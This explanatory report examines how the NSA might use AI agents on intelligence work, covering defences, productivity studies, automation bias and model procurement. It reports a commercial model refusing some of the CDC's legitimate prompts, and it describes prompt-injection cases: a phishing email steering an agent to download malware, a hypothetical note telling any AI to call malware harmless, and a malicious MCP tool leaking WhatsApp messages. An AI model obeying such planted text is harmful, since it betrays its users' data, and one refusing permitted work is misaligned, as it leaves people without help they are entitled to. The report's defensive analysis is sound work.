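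Language models add a danger that older software did not have, called *prompt injection*. A model receives its instructions and the documents it must read as text in the same input, so it may treat part of a document as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A malware author could similarly leave a note in the program's code telling any AI that reads it to report the file as harmless. The author wouldn't need to know whether the NSA uses such a tool, since adding the note would take almost no effort.

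The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only read records and write a draft, the instruction could make the draft misleading. If it can also send email or use outside websites, the instruction could make it leak what it has read. Even an innocent lookup might alert whoever runs a suspicious server that someone is asking about it.

The NSA's MCP guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool. The malicious tool looked harmless during installation and changed its instructions only after its second use. Its description then manipulated the application into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. Approving a tool once therefore gives little protection if its owner can change it later.

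The NSA and its partners recommend several overlapping defences:

- Give the model's real instructions priority over text in documents, and take account of how trustworthy each source is.
- Treat the output of every tool or agent as untrusted, and check it for hidden instructions before passing it on.
- Separate agents that read from agents that act, and run tools in isolated environments with a filter on outgoing connections.
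- Have a person approve high-impact actions, and let the system's designers or operators decide when approval is necessary.
- Log every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. The agencies describe checks on inputs as a partial remedy. Like any other classifier, a filter for hidden instructions can miss some and flag harmless text. Human approval adds little protection if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and not the source document.

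The guidance on agents also advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Very little of the NSA's intercepted data could count as non-sensitive. The guidance is aimed at governments as well as companies, and the NSA released it on 30 April 2026 (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026), little more than four months before Imbordino spoke.

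The agency has not published anything that shows how it treats agents that work with intercepts. It might consider drafting a report on a closed network low-risk if an analyst checks the result, it might keep agents away from intercepts for now, or it might hold itself to a different standard. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve cybersecurity and repeated its warnings about prompt injection and cascading failures.

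### Why access rules must bind the agent as well as the analyst

To read a classified file, an analyst must have a high enough security clearance and must need the information for a particular job. The second requirement is known as *need to know*, and it means that two people with the same clearance may be able to open different files.

An agent with access to all the files could undo this separation without anyone breaking in. Suppose the analyst on the shipyard case is not allowed to see a file about a human source inside the hosting company. The analyst asks how the agency knows who rented the server, and the agent answers from that file. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a user gets a program with more privileges to do something the user could not do directly.

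The agent should be able to open a record only if the analyst has permission to see it and the task requires it. The agencies recommend giving agents the fewest privileges their tasks require and checking permission at every request, because a check made only at start-up would miss later changes. For the NSA, the check would have to happen before the text reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a file secret is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded question or a hidden instruction might make the model reveal it.

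Each agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If ten agents shared one account, the logs would show that the account opened a file but not which agent did so or for whom. An intruder who took over an agent could also hide among its normal requests.

The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that the protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, and that its parts have no standard way to exchange permissions based on a user's role. In one case, a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub received blanket access to a user's private and public projects, which allowed malicious tools to copy private material into public view. The NSA advises organisations to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and to run the connecting software locally when the data are private.

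An agent's memory can also carry information across access boundaries. If the agent uses notes from one analyst's investigation in another's, it may reveal a secret without reopening the original file. The NSA would have to separate stored notes by access rights too, or delete them when the task ends.

The finished draft also needs protection. Under the NSA's data guidance, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the draft combines the shipyard's own logs with a top-secret intercept, the whole draft becomes top secret, and the agency can't send it to the shipyard as is. Deleting the sentence about the intercept may not be enough, because the remaining sentences could still reflect it. It would be safer to have a new agent that hasn't seen the intercept write the shipyard's version from the logs and other shareable records.

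Strict access rules also limit an agent's ability to connect information across sources, which is what makes agents attractive. If the analyst isn't allowed to see the intercepted message, the agent won't find it, and the draft will lack the clue that connects the server to the shipyard. One possible compromise would be a separate agent with wider access that looks for matches and reports them only to the official responsible for the intercept, who could then decide whether the analyst needs to know. That agent would have access to far more secrets than any ordinary analyst's tool, so the agency would have to guard it especially closely.

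## How much time is saved once people check the output

An AI agent may draft in minutes what would take an analyst days, but someone still has to check the draft, and other parts of the job take as long as before. The NSA has published no measurements of how long its investigations take, with or without AI, so testing the claim that work taking "days or weeks" will take much less time means relying on arithmetic and studies of similar work elsewhere.

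### When only part of a job gets faster

Suppose an analyst's task takes ten days, eight for reading and two for discussion and writing. Software that makes only the reading 20 times faster cuts those eight days to 0.4, so the whole task takes 2.4 days. If checking the software's work adds a day, the task takes 3.4 days.

The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. With an extra term for checking, it is:

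speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *c*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the software affects, *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, and *c* is the added checking time as a share of the original total. In the example, reading takes 80% of the original time (*p* = 0.8), the software makes it 20 times faster (*s* = 20), and checking adds 10% (*c* = 0.1), so the whole job becomes about 2.9 times faster.

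| Share of the ten days spent reading | Total with reading 20 times faster | Total with a day of checking added |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 50% | 5.3 days | 6.3 days |
| 20% | 8.1 days | 9.1 days |

Even if the software read everything instantly, the first task would still take three days. Halving the checking time instead would bring the total down to 2.9 days. Some drafts will also fail the check. If the analyst has to reject one in ten and do the reading by hand, the average rises by 0.8 days to 4.2.

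Outsiders don't know how much of an NSA investigation is spent reading. Some of the "days or weeks" may be spent waiting, for instance for the shipyard's lawyers to release its logs, and faster reading wouldn't shorten that wait.

### Microsoft's trials in 2024

Many of the early measurements come from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant for security teams called Security Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which half the participants had the assistant. Participants summarised a security incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and worked out how to respond. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial of this kind with 147 security professionals.

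Experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. People new to the work were 26% faster and 44% more accurate, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. The 73% in that headline applies only to choosing the right remedy; the gain on incident reports was 11%. If the same pattern held at the NSA, an assistant would improve new analysts' accuracy more than experienced analysts'.

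A laboratory task has no interruptions and usually no missing data. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) studied real security centres, comparing 89 organisations that had adopted the assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. Across 95,522 incidents, adopters' average time from opening an incident to resolving it had fallen by 30% relative to the others in the third month. There was no gain in the first month, and the 13% gain in the second could have been chance.

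The third-month result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Four of the five alternative versions of the analysis failed that test, though all five showed savings of 23% to 32%. The result is also an association, so the software may not have caused the savings. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation that buys new software may also hire more analysts in the same budget year.

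For the NSA's purposes, the biggest limitation is that the main analysis left out every incident that took more than 12 hours to resolve. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar figure, 32%. Neither version included the week-long investigations that Defense One's paraphrase of Imbordino seems to refer to. If a 30% saving also applied to them, a ten-day task would take seven days.

### A larger gain, mostly from not reading

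A later Microsoft trial reported a much larger figure. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts emails employees report as possible phishing (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or install malware). Each of 167 outside security analysts judged 25 emails. One group worked unaided. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

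With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true for the study's 93 emails, and that analysts never open the emails it labels harmless. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping those emails. With a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

In the experiment, analysts read the whole queue. Those who saw the agent's verdicts took 50.5 minutes on average, compared with 56.9 for the unaided group. (The study labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.) That is 11% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the agent greatly increased productivity when it was used to choose what analysts could skip, but made little difference to how long they took to read everything.

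Skipping can lead analysts to miss malicious emails when the agent is wrong. Bono changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "harmless" and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while unaided analysts missed 17%. Bono had even told the first group that about one in twenty of the agent's "harmless" verdicts would be wrong.

The same deference often helped, because most of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for the unaided group. They also did not simply accept the agent's warnings. They spent about 50% longer on each malicious email than the unaided group did, and were not significantly more likely to be misled by the agent's false alarms.

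Bono concludes that companies should hide the emails the agent calls harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But analysts who read those emails caught 54% of the planted misses. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent misses 24 of those. At the speeds in the trial, reading the 882 emails it would hide takes about 26 hours and finds about 13 more threats, or one every two hours. A company may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the time, but an intelligence agency looking for a warning of an attack might decide that it is. In a collection where useful items are far rarer, though, each extra find would take much longer.

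### A year in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field study of an agent. Two researchers worked as analysts in a large American university's security centre for about 14 months and built an agent around how their co-workers did the job. The agent took an alert, looked up the suspicious address, searched the logs, traced the device to its owner and drafted a report. It could only read data, and it ran on a small model inside the university's own network, as an intelligence agency would probably want.

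Six analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

| Analyst | Alerts | Own estimate of time by hand | Median time with the agent | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
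| A5 | 19 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per alert |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. The true saving could be larger, because the recorded times included interruptions, or smaller, because nobody timed the manual work and analysts chose which alerts to give the agent. A5's figures are hard to reconcile because they include a ten-minute saving on a job that takes only eight minutes.

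These times include checking, and the study shows that it matters how hard the output is to check. At first the agent reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. They used the agent on only three alerts in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the language model could not make up. Analysts used the agent on 105 more alerts, and in the last four weeks it handled almost half of the centre's alerts.

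Analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They deleted its expressions of doubt on 26 alerts, often because they had information the agent lacked. For example, its report expressed doubt about a type of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in the logs, but the analysts knew that students there often set up such tunnels for their own projects.

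One analyst caught an invented web address by asking the agent where it had come from. No independent analysts redid the alerts, so nobody knows how many other errors went unnoticed. The study therefore measures how fast people worked and how much of the draft they accepted, but not whether the final reports were right.

### Longer tasks with scattered evidence

Closing a security alert takes minutes, so these percentages may not carry over to work that takes weeks. The research group Epoch AI tested models on longer tasks from its own work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of its employees. The leading models averaged 65% in October 2026 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

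A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points more than the leading models had in October, so the best models are improving quickly. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, a task somewhat like intelligence work.

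In the research tasks, however, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings, the skill Imbordino described as getting "to the nuggets". An analyst can fix a clumsy paragraph in a minute, but may have to go back to the evidence to notice that a draft has left out the most important finding. In the ten-day example, the analyst could end up doing much of the eight days of reading after all.

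The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agency that uses one model to check another's drafts should therefore test whether the checker favours text that resembles its own.

Another test, AA-Briefcase from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to the problem of scattered evidence. It gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files to work from. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 of them, no model met half the criteria.

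Newer models have since replaced Fable 5. Meeting every criterion is also a strict test, and a draft that meets most of them could still save a lot of time if an analyst can quickly see what is missing. Given these results, it is more realistic for now to expect a good first draft of a long investigation than a finished report.

### What a person can still check

In late August, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a panel in Bethesda, Maryland, that what AI models produce "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He was talking about compliance with the law. Checking whether a draft is true is a separate job, because a draft can pass one check and fail the other.

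Taken literally, his rule would cancel out much of the benefit. In the missile-parts example, a query returned 3,000 messages, and an analyst could read a hundred a day. If a model summarised all 3,000, comparing each summary with its original once would take an analyst 30 working days, and three times would take 90. People will therefore have to check only part of what the model processes.

The obvious thing to check is the finished draft. If it makes 20 claims and cites two records for each, and an analyst needs ten minutes to read each record in context, the check takes six hours and 40 minutes, close to the day of checking in the earlier example. The check would catch claims that the cited records don't support, which are common in AI drafts, but it wouldn't reveal a message that the software had read and wrongly set aside.

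To check whether the AI missed anything important, people would have to sample the discarded messages, which works poorly when important ones are very rare, or run a few searches of their own.

A reviewer can check whether a query is legal before it runs, and a single query may cover thousands of messages. But an agent could easily run 200 queries in an hour. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need almost seven hours to approve them, so software would have to block forbidden queries. People would then check the blocking rules and a sample of the logs. This might satisfy Kosiba, who did not say that a person must check every item or every step.

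### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Checking catches errors only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can cause errors of commission, such as approving a draft that blames a server's new customer for connections made before the customer rented it, and errors of omission, such as never looking at a message because the software didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

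Trusting an automated system too much or too little can lead to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in the automated system and partly to an organisation that followed the system's settings by default. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

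Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to AI in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on AI more directly than bias.

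People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. At the NSA, an analyst who reads Persian poorly might similarly defer more to a machine translation, despite being less able to spot its mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

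The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, yet the 516 trials they count seem to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them, which would produce about 524 trials. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer.

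The comparison between the groups is firmer, and the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. It still doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, took the survey three years later and got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the other group. They also weren't intelligence analysts, who have more than ten seconds to decide but may have dozens of drafts to approve.

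### Making the second look count

Telling people how often the software is wrong doesn't seem to be enough. The analysts in Bono's trial knew the agent's error rate and still missed almost half of the errors he planted. Training may help, as the West Point results suggest. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that favours designs that prompt people to verify answers themselves. According to that research, explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The screenshots at the university fit this advice, since they let analysts check the evidence without redoing the search. But the study included only three alerts from before the change, too few to show that screenshots made the analysts' decisions more accurate.

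By Bono's figures, a reviewer who has seen the agent's verdict misses 46% of its errors, and one who hasn't misses 17%. At those rates, two reviewers who have seen the verdict would both miss 21% of the errors, and three would all miss 10%. If one of two reviewers hasn't seen the verdict, the pair would miss only 8% (0.46 × 0.17), so adding one such reviewer would help more than adding two who have seen it.

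These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but a convincing phishing email is likely to fool several people, so the true figures would be worse. A fresh reader may also be slower and raise more false alarms, as the unaided analysts in the trial did.

An agency could keep most of the gain in speed by having analysts read items in the machine's order but record their own judgment before seeing its verdict. The group that didn't know about the agent still had the agent's best guesses at the front of the queue, and this ordering accounted for most of the improvement in threats found per minute. Both aircraft experiments asked participants for an answer before giving them the advice, but neither tested whether this sequence reduced errors.

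More accurate software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The final output can still contain fewer errors. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, 2.5% of its answers end up wrong. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors, 0.8% end up wrong. But each hour of checking then catches fewer mistakes, so managers will be tempted to stop checking. They could plant known errors in drafts to see whether reviewers still notice them.

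### What an intelligence report has to show

Reviewers can check a draft against US intelligence agencies' written standards for analysis, rather than only judging whether it sounds right. The main standards are Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, and Directive 206, on sourcing, which both took their current general form in 2015. They apply mainly to finished analysis that draws on many sources, while an NSA report on an intercepted message is often one of those sources. An AI agent that combines intercepts, logs and malware would be doing something close to finished analysis.

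Several of the requirements are difficult for a language model to meet. The shipyard case shows what each would mean in practice.

| What the standards require | What an AI draft would have to show | In the shipyard case |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Where each record came from, how old it is and whether someone might have planted it | The message is a machine translation, and its writer may have expected surveillance |
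| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Which statements the records contain and which the model inferred | The logs show 600 megabytes leaving, while "ship designs" is a guess |
| Explain uncertainty | How likely each main judgment is, and why | The message may refer to a different server ending in 45 |
| Consider alternatives | Other explanations that fit the evidence | Another customer may have shared the server |
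| Cite sources | A reference that leads a reader to the original record | The rental record itself, rather than another agent's summary of it |

Directive 203 assigns probability ranges to words of likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. A language model can easily use these words, but they are accurate only if the events it describes happen about as often as those ranges imply. For example, of 100 judgments it calls likely, between 55 and 80 should prove true. To test this, the agency would need to know the outcomes, which it may never learn in intelligence work.

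The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might judge it likely that the new customer wrote the intercepted message, but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one ambiguous sentence. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Software could check drafts for that, but someone who has read the evidence still has to decide whether "low confidence" is the right description.

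People editing a draft can remove uncertainty that it stated correctly. The university's analysts deleted statements of uncertainty from about a quarter of the agent's drafts, and some had good reasons, such as knowing how students use the network. In an intelligence report, the analyst should state that reason so that a reader who doubts it can ask for the evidence. The agency could also keep both the original draft and the final version, so that it can check later which was more accurate.

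Alternative explanations also create extra work. A model told to offer three will usually produce three, whether or not the evidence supports any of them. An analyst then has to work out which ones are serious, and ruling out a shared server could mean another request to the hosting company and more days of waiting.

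## How the NSA obtains and runs commercial AI models

A company will probably supply whichever model drafts reports for NSA analysts. At the August panel in Bethesda, Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One reported that he did not say which companies the agency was talking to or which models it already uses. He also did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system.

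### What "access" can mean

Defense One pointed out that the word could cover several arrangements. The NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government network, or get access only for security testing.

| | Company's own service | Copy inside a government network | Access for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Questions pass through the company's computers | Questions stay inside the network | Testers can use invented data |
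| Updates | The company can change the model at any time | The model stays the same until someone installs a replacement | Testers usually get one version for a limited time |
| Control | The company can withdraw the model | The government decides when to switch it off | Access ends when the test does |

In intelligence work, even an analyst's question may be secret. Asking a public chatbot about the trading company's sales manager would reveal the NSA's interest in him.

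In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers through a service authorised under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. But FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so this authorisation wouldn't allow an analyst to enter a top-secret intercept.

Ordinary commercial models may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard version of Anthropic's Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An NSA analyst who asks about malware or missile parts could easily run into similar refusals.

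### Running a model on a closed network

The most detailed public account of how a commercial model runs inside national security systems comes from a lawsuit. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users that the Pentagon had been using since March 2025. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but the order doesn't describe the NSA's set-up.

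A trained model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

After that, the model runs on servers inside the network. An analyst's question and any records a search program retrieves go to those servers, and the answer comes back the same way, so the model needs no internet connection. Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

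The model does not change as analysts use it, and engineers can't patch it like an ordinary program. To correct a fault, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the government then has to test and install. Analysts on a closed network may therefore have an older model than the public does. Scores rose quickly in Epoch AI's tests, so even a short delay could matter.

A closed network also needs its own chips. A model made of a trillion one-byte numbers needs at least 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory for each running copy, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each or six newer chips with 192 gigabytes each. If a copy takes one second to process an item, keeping up with 10 million items a day would take 116 copies, which is about 1,500 of the older chips or 700 of the newer ones. Real servers process many items at once, so the agency would need fewer chips. Even so, if it were short of chips,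 it might have to save its language model for items already ranked highly by a program that needs less computing power.

The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a May New York Times report that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, which reportedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that the White House also approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion for classified data centres.

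### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. They must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They should adapt commercial or open-source systems from a range of suppliers, and may develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial one.

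Several of its orders bear directly on how the NSA gets and tests models.

| Due date | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A plan for secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI | White House officials, with the NSA's director and others |
| 3 September | A policy on governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
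| 3 October | Purchasing rules that quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Shared exchanges for AI data and models | The NSA's director and three other officials |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | The Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence |

The memorandum gave agencies 90 days for the tasks due in September and 120 days for those due in October. Outsiders can't easily tell which deadlines the agencies met, because the testing methods go to White House officials before any publication and the annex ordered within 90 days is classified. The computing facilities also depend on money from Congress, so a plan delivered in September wouldn't necessarily have led to any new chips.

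NSPM-11 also tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A fixed copy of a model on a closed network already meets most of this requirement, but a model running on the company's own computers does not. The company could turn it off whatever the contract says, and the government could only sue or cancel the contract afterwards.

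As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't explicitly mention usage limits, though officials could argue that such limits "prevent use". Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to meet urgent operational needs. That would give the NSA a formal way to keep a supplier that the Pentagon wanted to drop.

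Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees NSPM-11 as a way to manage dependence on commercial AI. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Michael Horowitz, he argues that the government relies on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Buying from several rivals keeps any one of them from becoming a choke point. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the study of automation bias that used aircraft experiments, thinks NSPM-11 keeps more of the Biden-era memorandum it replaced than it changes.

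Using several suppliers creates extra work. Each model needs separate testing, and a prompt or safeguard that works with one may fail with another. If the agency had four models and replaced each twice a year, its testers would have eight new models to approve each year.

Another memorandum, signed a week later, gave the NSA more authority over the security of classified networks across the government, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The agency therefore helps set the security rules for the kind of network it would run these models on.

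### The executive order on testing

NSPM-11 is easy to confuse with an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier, on 2 June. The order deals with unreleased models and the risk that people will use them for hacking. It directs national security agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

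The NSA's director decides, in consultation with other offices, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order rules out a mandatory licensing or approval process. In August, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Defense One noted that Kosiba's remarks that month did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it.

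The programme could give the NSA early access to new models, but analysts would not necessarily be able to use them. A company that lends a model for a month of hacking tests has not agreed to let the agency run it on intercepts. The agency would still have to buy the model, install it on a classified network and get it approved for that use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dealings with the NSA have drawn more press coverage than any other supplier's, and a dispute over its terms shows how such arrangements can go wrong. Until early 2026, the company had a good relationship with the Pentagon, a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous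 warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also thought its model, Claude, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended and was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

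The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, having to call would have been a serious problem during a battle.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a term the law reserves for the danger that an adversary may sabotage a national security system. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

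Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The talks continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

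In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. Anthropic replied that it had no access to the copies it had delivered. On 9 March it filed two suits, one in California and one in Washington, DC, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

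### Mythos at the NSA

On 7 April, with both cases under way, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Within two weeks, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model. The agency did not respond to a request for comment.

The White House was by then looking for a way around the label. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) quoted a source who called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then personally approved supplying Anthropic's models to the NSA, according to the New York Times report that The Decoder relayed.

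Anthropic also seems to have engineers inside the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, relaying the Financial Times, says that about half a dozen were there to adapt the model and support its use. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations. This differs from the arrangement in the court order, in which Anthropic hands over a model and has no further access to it. Engineers on site may see prompts that the company could not see from its own offices.

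In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, during a dispute over export controls. The Commerce Department used those controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

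Michael had warned that Anthropic might cut off the military, but the government caused this loss. A contract clause that stops a company from disabling a model would not have prevented it. The episode suggests that some NSA staff were using a version that Anthropic controlled, because a copy on a closed network would have kept working unless someone ordered its removal.

All the reported uses of Mythos concern network security. In August, the New York Times wrote that the NSA was using it experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Financial Times described its use in offensive cyber operations. These reports don't show that Mythos sifts intercepts, which is a different task from finding software flaws. Anthropic's Pentagon policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence,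 which makes such a use possible but isn't evidence that it happens.

### Two courts, two answers

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had broken the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court said the Pentagon was still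 free to choose another supplier.

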